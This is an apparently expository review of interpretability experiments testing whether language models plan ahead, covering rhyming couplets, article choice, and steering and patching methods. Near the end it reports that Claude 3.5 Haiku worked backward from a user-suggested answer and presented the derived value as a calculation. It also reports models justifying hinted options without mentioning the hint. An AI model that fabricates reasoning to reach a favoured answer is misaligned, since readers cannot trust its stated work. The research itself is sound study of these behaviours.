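To ablate a feature, a researcher sets its strength to zero at a chosen position, and the rest of the forward pass continues without it. Some studies, including the one by Lindsey and colleagues, go further and clamp the feature to a negative multiple of its usual strength. If a "rabbit" feature usually has a strength of 3, setting it to zero changes it by 3, while clamping it to minus twice its usual strength takes it to −6, a change of 9. The larger change may put the model in a state that it never reaches on its own.

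Steering adds a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the activation at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$\mathbf{h} \rightarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

The vector can be a feature's direction or come from comparing two sets of prompts. *What's the plan?* takes lines that rhyme with "pain" and lines that rhyme with "sick", averages the activations at one position within each set, and subtracts the "sick" average from the "pain" average. Adding the difference at that position in a new "sick" line should make the next line rhyme with "pain". A strength of 1 often worked, but the paper uses 1.5 because the effect was more consistent.

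In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts that ideally differ in one key detail, then pastes an activation from one run into the same place in the other. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes this as a way to find which activations are enough to flip the answer. A patched activation is at least one that the model produced, but it carries everything that differs between the two prompts. If two first lines differ in topic as well as rhyme, the patch changes both.

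### Controls

A large enough edit anywhere can disrupt a model's output, so the first control is an edit of equal size that is unrelated to the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen compared their edits with edits to randomly chosen features at the same position. Setting random features to zero occasionally made the model's answers worse, but amplifying them didn't make the answers better. An edit that only makes the output worse is therefore weaker evidence than one that produces a particular new result.

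Researchers also need to test an edit at several strengths. In an experiment on antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Haiku to give synonyms instead, but they had to apply the synonym features at six times their natural strength. At natural strength, the edit would have looked like a failure. The right range also varies by task. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tested two small open models and found that the effect of rhyme edits on attention grew roughly in proportion to their strength, up to about 15. Edits to a recalled fact had almost no effect until their strength passed a threshold.

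The last control is to read what the model writes. A strong edit towards "green" may produce a line that ends in "green" but makes no sense, and scoring only the final word would count that line as a success.

### The carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers expected the model to improvise and set out to show that it didn't plan.

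Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from the output "rabbit" with an attribution graph, which maps how strongly each feature raises or lowers others. Much of the path ran through the line break before the second line. Features for the sound of "it", active at the end of "grab it", fed into features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. These fed into features at the end of the second line that raise the probability of "rabbit". Other features at the line break promoted parts of possible rhymes, such as the "ab" sound in "grab".

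The graph describes a replacement model built around a cross-layer transcoder, so the researchers treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it by editing activations in Claude itself.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", the other candidate. They then suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. This feature responds to the word in many contexts, even when it is misspelled. With this edit, the model wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense but no longer rhymed.

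Next they moved the "green" edit along the text, one token at a time. The edit changed the final word's probability only at the line break. This is a good control because the edit is the same at every position, so its size alone can't explain the effect.

They also traced the word "like", from the middle of the original line. The "rabbit" features at the line break raised features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to a different transition that suited "habit". The researchers also sampled 500 rewrites of the whole line for each edit, and found that its structure changed along with its ending.

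Finally, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If every poem got both words, that is 35 successes out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%.

Some of the lines are impressive. After a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with "green" injected and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" with "rabbit" injected. Others are clumsier, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude. One "rabbit" injection produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

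### How far the experiment reaches

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their dictionary may lack the right features or that the model may not always plan. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so we can't use that fraction to estimate how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes.

The researchers' method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, across all the behaviours they studied. They describe the published cases as existence proofs and a biased sample, since these are the cases where the tools worked. Anthropic adds that understanding the circuits for even a short prompt takes a few hours of human effort, which helps explain why there are so few published cases.

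The replacement model also limits what some of the tests can show. When the researchers edit a feature, they hold activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer. Effects on features before that layer therefore agree with the graph automatically and are not evidence for it. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the text the model writes, which don't have this problem.

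Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a closed model. Jacopin points out that outside researchers can't inspect it or repeat the experiment on it, so the result remains one laboratory's observation until others find the same thing in other models. Several groups have since tried with open models, and their results conflict.

### What injection and suppression each prove

The "green" result proves that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use a word placed at the line break to steer the rest of the line. That could be true even of a model that normally keeps no such word there. A later position might read from the line break because line breaks often hold other useful information, and so pick up whatever the researcher inserted.

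Suppression is the better test of what the model does by itself, because the "rabbit" feature was already active before any edit. But clamping the feature to −6 may send later positions a signal against "rabbit", which could keep the word out even if the feature's natural strength of 3 had made no difference. Setting the feature to exactly zero would be a cleaner test. If "rabbit" disappeared at zero, the model must have been relying on the feature, whereas suppression that required a large negative value would show much less.

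The attribution graph fills part of this gap because it traces the feature's influence at its natural strength, but only in the replacement model. Together with the edits, it makes planning the most likely explanation for this couplet. The 25-poem test is weaker evidence because it measures only injection.

Injecting a word can also produce a line that looks planned when it wasn't. Suppose a researcher adds "green" at every position in the line. This boosts the word at each step, so the model writes it as soon as the grammar allows. The line may well end there, even though the model chose each word only when its turn came. Lindsey and colleagues edited only one position, the line break, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Every later position can attend to the line break and pick up the same boost, so the model could easily have produced "Helpful and green" this way.

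"Upon the meadow's verdant green" is harder to explain as a boost, since the words before "green" prepare for it. But a "green" feature might directly raise the probability of related words such as "meadow" and "verdant", without the model working backward from the ending. Hanna and Ameisen control for such direct effects by freezing the model's other features while they edit the planned word's feature. If the edit still has its full effect on the next token, that effect doesn't depend on the other features.

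The position test can also mislead. Jacopin used a similar edit on Gemma 2 2B, with a prompt ending in "And found a hidden passage", just before the rhyming word. Injecting "around" at the last token raised its probability to 0.457, while injecting it at any earlier token left the probability at about 0.00000005. Plotted by position, this looks like the result for Claude, with one sharp spike and nothing elsewhere. But a spike is evidence of planning only if it comes well before the word, and this one comes at the last token, where the model is about to choose the rhyme. In a July 2026 revision, Jacopin stopped calling this position the planning site and reported that the same edit has no effect at the line break in the models tested.

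### Why a failed edit proves little

An edit can fail because the model has the same information somewhere else. In a couplet, the last word of the first line carries the rhyme sound, whether or not the line break also does. If the model can use either, editing only one may have no effect.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) borrows the terms AND, OR and ADDER gates for the ways parts of a model can combine. It tells them apart with two kinds of edit, one that disrupts a working run and one that repairs a disrupted run. The table applies the idea to two copies of "rabbit".

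| How the model uses the copies | Remove one copy | Add one copy where there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | "Rabbit" survives | "Rabbit" appears |
| It needs both (AND) | "Rabbit" disappears | Nothing changes |
| Their effects add up (ADDER) | "Rabbit" becomes less likely | "Rabbit" becomes more likely |

Researchers would miss the plan in the first row if they only removed copies one at a time, and the plan in the second row if they only added copies.

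Ma and Rui found something like the AND case in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Replacing the whole activation at the line break with one from a different rhyme redirected 63% of lines to the new rhyme at the best layer. When they replaced individual attention heads, none had a measurable effect. Three heads at the line break gave at least 95% of their attention to the rhyming word, but replacing all three together still did almost nothing. Replacing five redirected 46% of lines. If the researchers had stopped at three, they could have concluded that attention to the rhyming word didn't matter.

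Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B with vectors made by subtracting one set of activations from another, but the target word got a probability below 0.5% for each of 20 groups of rhymes. The same procedure changed a factual answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%, so the procedure wasn't broken. It may still have been unsuited to rhymes or applied in the wrong place. With a similar vector, *What's the plan?* got the larger Gemma 2 9B to end a line with "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing".

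### Later Claude models

Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024. Anthropic has since published rhyme edits on two later models, using different tools.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) returns to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. It uses two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other turns the description back into an activation. The researchers train the pair so that the rebuilt activation matches the original.

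At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. This is weak evidence by itself, because the descriptions sometimes contain false details. The describing model might also infer "rabbit" from the carrot and the rhyme, even if Opus 4.6 hadn't yet done so.

The researchers therefore edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned both versions into activations and took the difference, $\Delta$. Then they added it at the line break, scaled to the length of the original activation:

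$$\mathbf{h} \rightarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model never ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". However, the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines became incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

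This result supports the claim that the line break influences the ending in Opus 4.6, but it is harder to interpret than the Haiku result. The edit changed both the planned word and the topic, from carrots to cheese, and cheese alone makes "mouse" more likely. Changing only "carrots" to "cheese" would show how much of the effect comes from the topic.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse", at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The Haiku result is valuable because it confirms the original finding without a transcoder, though both results come from the same company. For Opus 4.6, the researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be lost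 when the activation is rebuilt. Any of these would make the replacement fail even if the model plans.

The other study, from July 2026, is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It looks for directions in activation space that make the model more likely to produce a given word, either now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers average the effect of a small change in an activation on the final layer at the same and later positions, over 1,000 prompts:

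$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}} \right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the unembedding gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers can measure how much of an activation lies along the directions for two words and swap the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, "fight" was already visible in the activations, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the line ended with "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", as one would expect if the model chooses earlier words to fit a planned ending.

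In one way this is a fairer test than injecting "green", because both endings rhyme and suit the poem. But the researchers applied the swap at every token position, so the result doesn't show that the model relied on a plan made at the start of the line. They also chose the "light" direction because it tends to make the model produce "light", now or later, and an edit like that can make the word more likely at every position. The change to "morning" is the best evidence against that explanation, although a "light" direction might also raise the probability of "morning" because the two words often occur together.

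The study does have a strong control for edit size in a different task, in which the model selects an item in a category and then names it. The researchers split each item's representation into a part built from these word directions and a remainder, and scaled both to the same magnitude. Swapping the first part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, so the direction of the edit mattered far more than its size.

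The swaps also work on more than one model. The researchers used 50 factual prompts with an unstated middle step, such as one about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across the prompts, a swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These prompts test hidden reasoning rather than planning, but the results suggest the tool is reliable enough for a larger study of couplets. Swapping the words only at the line break in such a study could test whether Sonnet 4.5 depends on a rhyme chosen before the line begins.

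## Testing whether an expected word shapes the words before it

In a couplet, it is hard to judge whether the middle of a line leads up to its rhyme, because many different phrases could come before "rabbit". The choice between "a" and "an" gives a cleaner test. English has "an accountant" but "a bookkeeper", so a model that is about to name a profession has to choose the article before it writes the noun. The test checks only the article, which either matches the noun or doesn't.

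Hanna and Ameisen built three tasks of this kind and ran them on Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Task | Example prompt | Word to choose | Later word | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| el/la (Spanish) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) | 411 |

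### From "accountant" to "an"

Each a/an prompt follows one completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist," which cues the model to continue with an article and a noun. To find out how Qwen-3 14B produces "an", the researchers used transcoders to trace which features raise the activity of which others.

At the word "is", features for accounting are already active. They feed into features that promote "accountant" or its first letters. These activate features that promote the articles, which raise the probability of "an". The "accountant" features seem to represent the word wherever it is relevant, so they aren't special to planning.

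The model can predict the article well without settling on one noun. Suppose the next word is certain to be "a" or "an", and the word after it will be "accountant", "auditor" or "bookkeeper", with invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The best prediction gives "an" a probability of 0.7, which requires only a good estimate of which nouns are likely.

### What happens when researchers edit the noun

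A model that always wrote "a" would get 77% of the a/an prompts right, so Hanna and Ameisen report recall for each article separately. Recall for "an" is the share of prompts requiring "an" on which the model predicts it. Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", recall was zero in the 0.6B and 1.7B models because they always predicted "a". It rose steadily through the 4B and 8B models and exceeded 0.8 in the 14B model.

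To test whether the noun features caused these results, the researchers wrote a program to select features that were active at "is" and met one of two conditions: the feature promoted the expected noun, or the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. They set these features to zero on prompts that a model got right and multiplied them by five on prompts it got wrong.

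Setting the features to zero made the correct article less likely, and amplifying them made it much more likely, but almost only on prompts that needed "an". Amplifying random features had no such effect. The natural explanation is that "a" is the default, so a model needs information about the upcoming noun only to write "an".

Amplification also worked on the 4B and 8B models, so they must already have a usable connection from the noun to the article. Their errors seem to arise earlier in the circuit, since they had far fewer noun features active on the "an" prompts they got wrong than on those they got right. The 14B model had many active in both cases, so its remaining errors probably have some other cause.

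### Models that get the noun right and the article wrong

A small model might fail these tasks because it can't name the profession or do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen checked for this by supplying the article or verb and letting the model continue.

After the correct article, the larger models wrote the expected noun more than 80% of the time, and even the small ones did moderately well. After the wrong article, the best models still wrote it 30% to 40% of the time, producing phrases like "a accountant". The rest of the time they wrote something else, which suggests that the early "accountant" representation is often an expectation the model can revise.

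The is/are task gives a clearer result. Every model wrote the right number after the correct verb, and the small models nearly always did so after the wrong verb too. But when the models had to choose the verb themselves, the two smallest failed on cases where the answer was "is", and the 4B model did slightly worse than chance. They wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". Models of 8B and larger chose "is" correctly every time.

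The small models could do the arithmetic but didn't use the result to choose the verb. They may not have had the result in time, because a model could work out "1" only after writing "are", which would be improvisation. However, some of the poorly performing models already had features for the number before writing the verb, but these were too weak to change it.

The ability also seems to depend on the task and the training data, since the instruction-tuned models were much better than the base models at choosing "is" but slightly worse at choosing "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest this is because instruction tuning emphasises maths, while the a/an prompts look more like ordinary text.

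### Two explanations without planning

The "accountant" feature might raise "an" directly, which could explain the a/an result without planning. This could happen if the feature's direction in activation space happens to lie close to the direction for "an". Combined with a separate mechanism that promotes both articles whenever a noun is due, this direct effect would be enough to produce the right article.

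When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits with the model's other features frozen, leaving only direct effects, the results were much weaker. Setting the noun features to zero did less harm, and amplifying them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the noun features' influence must therefore pass through later features, such as those that promote the articles.

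They also amplified the same noun features in unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. This is further evidence against a built-in boost to the article, and it suggests that the noun features affect the article mainly when the sentence already calls for one.

The other explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit spanning two tokens. Writing "an" would then be like writing the first half of a long word. But models show the same pattern with "is 1", as in "there is 1 dog left", and it is much less plausible that a model stores this as a unit.

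Each of the two replies is strongest on a different task. The single-unit explanation is weak in the is/are task, but the direct effects there, though small, were larger than in the a/an task. No single result rules out both explanations equally well, but planning explains the two tasks together more simply than a separate explanation for each.

### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The models did poorly on the Spanish task. Their recall of the feminine article "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6, and editing the noun features had little effect. The models had few such features, and those few responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender and so doesn't help in choosing the article. Hanna and Ameisen think this may be because Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

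Chinese gave better results. It requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the right one depends on the noun. The researchers wrote ten sentences, each about to mention a different noun, and replaced the noun features in one sentence with those from another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases for the least responsive model and 52% for the most responsive, and the rate generally rose with model size.

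About half of this effect remained when they allowed only direct effects. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a noun feature may make them more likely without any intermediate step. The Chinese result is therefore weaker evidence of planning than the English ones, and ten sentences are too few to be conclusive.

### Changing the answer in 23 models

*What's the plan?* tests article choice without transcoders, which made it practical to cover 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It pairs nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and uses questions that suggest one noun without naming it. As with rhymes, it builds steering vectors by comparing average activations on 13 questions for each noun. It then adds them at a single position near the end of a new question.

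In every model, steering from a noun that takes "a" towards one that takes "an", such as from "whale" to "elephant", made "an" more common and "a" less common. Steering the other way did the reverse. Steering also made the target noun more frequent, but on questions that strongly suggested the other noun, the target stayed far below its normal frequency. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

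This result is impressively broad, but the steering vector contains everything that differs between the two sets of questions. All the "elephant" questions lead to "an". If the activations at the end of a question already favour one article, the vector could change the article directly, and the model would then choose a noun to match. Hanna and Ameisen's edits are less likely to have this problem because they target features selected for their connection to the noun.

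A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B addresses the problem for verbs. It uses questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost", and each answer starts with "Now there". The researchers steered the model at the question mark to change the answer from 3 to 1 or from 1 to 3.

| Steering | New verb | New number |
|---|---|---|
| From "are 3" to "is 1" | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| From "is 1" to "are 3" | 52.8% | 0% |

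On the question about keys, the model steered towards 1 wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". The verb alone therefore can't explain the number, and the steering must have changed something about the answer itself.

Steering towards 3, however, changed the verb in more than half of the cases but never produced the number 3. This is what we would expect if the vector carried "are", or the idea of a plural, rather than a planned answer. The averages also come from very few test questions. There were only ten for each answer, so a single question that responded as strongly as the one about keys would account for nearly all of the 9.4%. The experiment shows that a planned number can influence the verb in at least one case, but not that it usually does.

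Researchers could easily run the same control on articles by supplying "a" or "an" themselves and checking whether steering still changes the noun.

### Fitting a phrase to a planned word

Choosing an article is a minimal case of backward planning, since the model has only two options. To look for longer preparation, Hanna and Ameisen took features that each promote one word, such as "night" or "dream", and that had been active shortly before that word in couplets. They amplified these features by a factor of three, five or seven while the models continued short fragments from TinyStories, where the context gave no reason to expect the word.

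Each output had to pass three tests:

- it contained the word
- it was coherent up to that point
- the words before it had changed to suit it.

A program checked the first, another language model judged the second, and the researchers checked a sample by hand for the last two.

Some outputs passed all three tests. A story that would have continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". Steering towards "dream" produced phrases such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but even for Qwen-3 14B, only about 10% of outputs passed. Strong steering often made a model insert the word where it didn't fit, or write only that word.

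The 10% figure is weak evidence of how often models plan by themselves, because the researchers imposed a word that the story didn't need. The third test is also easier to pass than it looks, because almost any coherent sentence that contains "night" has suitable words before it, whether or not the model chose them with "night" in mind. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features may work by promoting familiar phrases that end in the target word. This would be planning over two or three words, which is consistent with the little planning they found across whole lines of verse.

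### Working back from a suggested answer

The same question applies to much longer text when a model explains its reasoning. If it already has an answer, it may choose steps that lead to it, much as it chooses "an" to suit "accountant".

Lindsey and colleagues found a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku where an expected answer shaped an earlier step. They asked the model to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, in a prompt that said the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

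In the attribution graph, features for the suggested "4" and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 feed into features for dividing by 5, which lead to 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or the division moved the model away from writing 0.8.

The number 0.8 alone would prove nothing, because the cosine in radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. The more convincing evidence is that when the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. On a problem the model could solve, which involved the square root of 0.64, changing the suggestion did not change its final answer.

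This is unusually clear evidence for the backward half of planning, because the circuit contains a step from the goal to the number needed to reach it. The forward half is missing in one sense, since the user supplied the goal, so Nainani and colleagues would label the case "can't say". Lindsey and colleagues also had a good idea of what they would find when they chose the example. As with the couplet, they can't explain why the model attended to the hint.

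Hints also influence reasoning in other models. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave several families of language models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. Before a model had written any reasoning, probes could predict whether it would justify the hinted option without mentioning the hint. An explanation can omit the hint and still be faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any written account of a highly parallel computation has to be selective. The arithmetic case is more serious because the model presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation when it derived the number from the answer.

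### Answers fixed before the reasoning begins

A model may also have an answer before it starts to explain. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five open models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Linear probes on the activations just before the reasoning predicted the final answer with scores of at least 0.988 on two tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes did worst on logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, the task on which written reasoning improved accuracy most.

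Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards the opposite answer. This changed answers more often than steering equally hard in an unrelated direction, and the reasoning sometimes changed to match. In one case, a model justified its new answer to a sports question by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, models stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Only the first kind of response resembles backward planning, because its intermediate statements support the new answer.

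Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar in two reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a software tool. Probes predicted the decision before the reasoning began, with scores above 0.9. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

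One user asked to hear "Baby Shark" when the only available tool changed the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B responded that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100 with that tool.

Both studies kept steering while the model wrote, so these examples may not show a model writing towards a conclusion. Adding "green" at every word of a couplet has the same weakness. Steering towards "plausible" could make each new statement a little more favourable, and the final answer could then follow from those statements. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their steering may also have acted directly on the answer, and they had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tried. A better test would edit activations only before the reasoning starts.

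There is also good evidence that written steps often determine the answer. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had models follow chains of two to six facts about made-up words and write down each step. They replaced the activations at one written step with activations from a run where that step had a different result. If the model used the step, its final answer should change to a specific word that the researchers could predict.

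For Qwen3-4B, this happened in 77% of cases, compared with 11% when the same activations were put at a random position. For Qwen3-1.7B, it happened in 55% of cases, falling from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones. Because the facts are made up, the model has no remembered answer to start from, so this task favours genuine reasoning. A familiar question would favour an early answer.

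The difficulty of the question matters in much larger models too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly tested recall, probes could detect the final answer long before it was apparent from the written reasoning. On hard science questions, the models seemed to work out more of the answer as they wrote. Stopping once a probe was confident cut tokens by up to 80% on the easy questions but only up to 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. A model can write towards its own answer only once it has one, and on hard problems it often needs the written steps to find that answer.

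## Why studies of rhyming couplets disagree

A couplet can test planning across a whole line, while choosing between "a" and "an" requires looking ahead only a word or so. After Lindsey and colleagues reported planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, several groups tried nearly the same task on open models. Nainani and colleagues found no planning in Gemma 2 2B. *What's the plan?* calls planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that Qwen3 models plan forward but not backward, and Ma and Rui found that only one of fourteen models relies on a rhyme stored at the line break.

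The studies conflict much less in their measurements than in their conclusions. Three of them include Qwen3 models, and in all three an edit at the end of the first line could change the rhyme of the second. Two of these three also edited the line break separately, which had little effect in Qwen3. The researchers mostly disagree about which edits are evidence of a plan and what it takes for a line to suit its ending.

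### A particular word or only a sound

Nainani and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B the carrot line, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that met their definition of planning at any step before "habit". The circuit for "habit" contained one group of features for sounds such as "et" and another for phrases about compulsion, such as "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step, just before the model wrote it.

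The line seems improvised. "Crunchy" suits a carrot much better than a habit, as if the model had described the carrot before choosing a rhyme. But this is a single couplet, and the method could miss a plan for a sound. It counts a feature only if the later word is among the tokens that feature promotes most, and a feature for the sound of "grab it" might mainly promote fragments of words. The feature dictionary also came from the base version of the model and covered only the MLPs.

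The other studies count any word with the right sound as a success, so an edit can succeed even if the model represents no particular word in advance. For example, *What's the plan?* sorted rhyming words into ten groups and made steering vectors from up to 85 first lines per group. It then steered each model between 20 pairs of groups and sampled 1,000 couplets for each pair.

A smaller experiment in the same paper tested steering towards either "light" or "night". These words rhyme, so if a model stored only the sound at the line break, steering there should not favor one over the other. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. The second figure is promising, but the vectors came from a handful of first lines written to strongly suggest one of the two words. A line that suggests "night" is probably about darkness, and the vector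 could have carried that topic, which would make "night" more likely once the model reached the end of the next line.

### Editing the word that sets the rhyme

Most of the positive results come from edits at the end of the first line, where the rhyming word is. When *What's the plan?* steered its 23 models at that point, most wrote the new rhyme about as often as they normally wrote the correct one. The exceptions were models that rhymed poorly to begin with.

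Hanna and Ameisen edited transcoder features instead. They started with 985 first lines on 43 topics and found features for sounds at the end of each line. Qwen3 often represents a rhyme with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. The researchers multiplied the original rhyme features by −3, added those of another couplet at seven times their usual strength, and had the model write the second line. The 8B and 14B models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if only the vowel had to match. Even the 14B model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without any edit, so these results are better than they seem.

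In all these experiments, editing the last word of the first line can change the rhyme without changing any plan, because that word sets the sound that the second line has to match. Suppose the line ends in "pain", and a researcher edits the activation there until it resembles the one for "sick". A model that improvises will write most of its second line without regard to the ending. When it needs a rhyme, it will get the sound of "sick" from the edited activation and write "quick". The rhyme changes as the researcher intended, although the model never planned it. Typing "sick" into the prompt would have the same effect and wouldn't be evidence of planning either.

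*What's the plan?* treats successful steering as evidence of forward planning, on the grounds that an edit couldn't predictably change a later word unless the edited position held a planning representation. But the model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is a counterexample, since editing its "6" predictably changes every later number.

These edits also appear to act on the input. Steering on the last word typically works in the lower layers, before the model has processed the word much. In one example, Ma and Rui replaced the activation for "dark" with the one for "night" at the first layer of a Gemma model, and the second line then ended in "a strange and eerie light". Replacing an activation that early is nearly the same as changing the word in the prompt.

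Hanna and Ameisen's edit is more selective but has the same weakness. A feature for the sound "-ayed" on the word "stayed" describes both that word and the rhyme to come. Their 40% result therefore shows that these features help control the rhyme, which we would expect whether the model plans or improvises.

A ranking of models by how well they respond to steering may partly reflect how strongly each one was steered. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that *What's the plan?* multiplied every steering vector by 1.5, although the vectors' lengths varied from about 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. The lengths alone don't prove much, because activations also differ in size between models. In Jacopin's own attempt at the method, steering halved how often Llama 3.2 3B rhymed and made Gemma 2 2B rhyme more, but Jacopin steered at a fixed, late layer, while *What's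 the plan?* searched for the layer that worked best.

### The line break in Gemma 3 27B

Editing the activations at the line break leaves the rhyming word intact, so the model can still attend to that word. If the rhyme changes anyway, the model must be getting information about the rhyme from the line break. Ma and Rui tested this with five pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "doom" and "dread". They sampled 20 completions for each pair. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the line break's activations at every layer.

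| Model | Rhyming word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma 3 27B is the clear exception. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time, swaps at the rhyming word worked in the early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30 of 62. Swaps at the line break started to work at about the same depth and peaked in layer 33, at 63%. Ma and Rui call this a handoff because the later layers seem to get the rhyme from the line break rather than the word.

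The 95% interval for the peak is 48% to 78%, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Five pairs are too few to estimate the rate precisely or to tell whether it depends on the rhyme. But other experiments support the handoff itself. Ma and Rui also made steering vectors for ten groups of rhymes, using 100 first lines for each, and applying these at the line break in layers 30 to 40 redirected 85% to 95% of lines. *What's the plan?* also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma 3 27B, and in Gemma 2 9B, but in none of its other models. Size alone can't explain this pattern, since steering worked well in Gemma 2 9B but not in the larger Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3 70B.

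Replacing the five attention heads redirected 46% of lines, but those heads could have been carrying information from anywhere in the prompt. Ma and Rui used path patching to isolate the information that came from the rhyming word. They ran the original prompt with only the rhyming word's activation replaced and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. Then they ran the unmodified prompt and inserted the recorded outputs. This redirected 57% of lines, or about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads, or with heads that attend to the comma, had no effect. The 90% figure is also imprecise because it comes from the same five pairs.

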